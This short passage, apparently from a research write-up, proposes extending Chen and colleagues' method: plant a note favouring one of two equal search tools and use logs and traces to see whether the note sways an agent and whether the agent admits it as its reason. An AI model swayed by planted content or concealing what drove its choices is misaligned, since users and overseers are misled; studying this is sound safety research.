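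The researchers wrote the tool call themselves, so their experiment tests how a model uses a result, not how it chooses to make a call. One could adapt Chen and colleagues' method to test that choice. An experimenter would give an agent two equally good search tools, plant a note that favours one of them, and use the log to find the runs in which the note changes the agent's choice of tool. The traces from those runs would show how often the agent gives the note as its reason.
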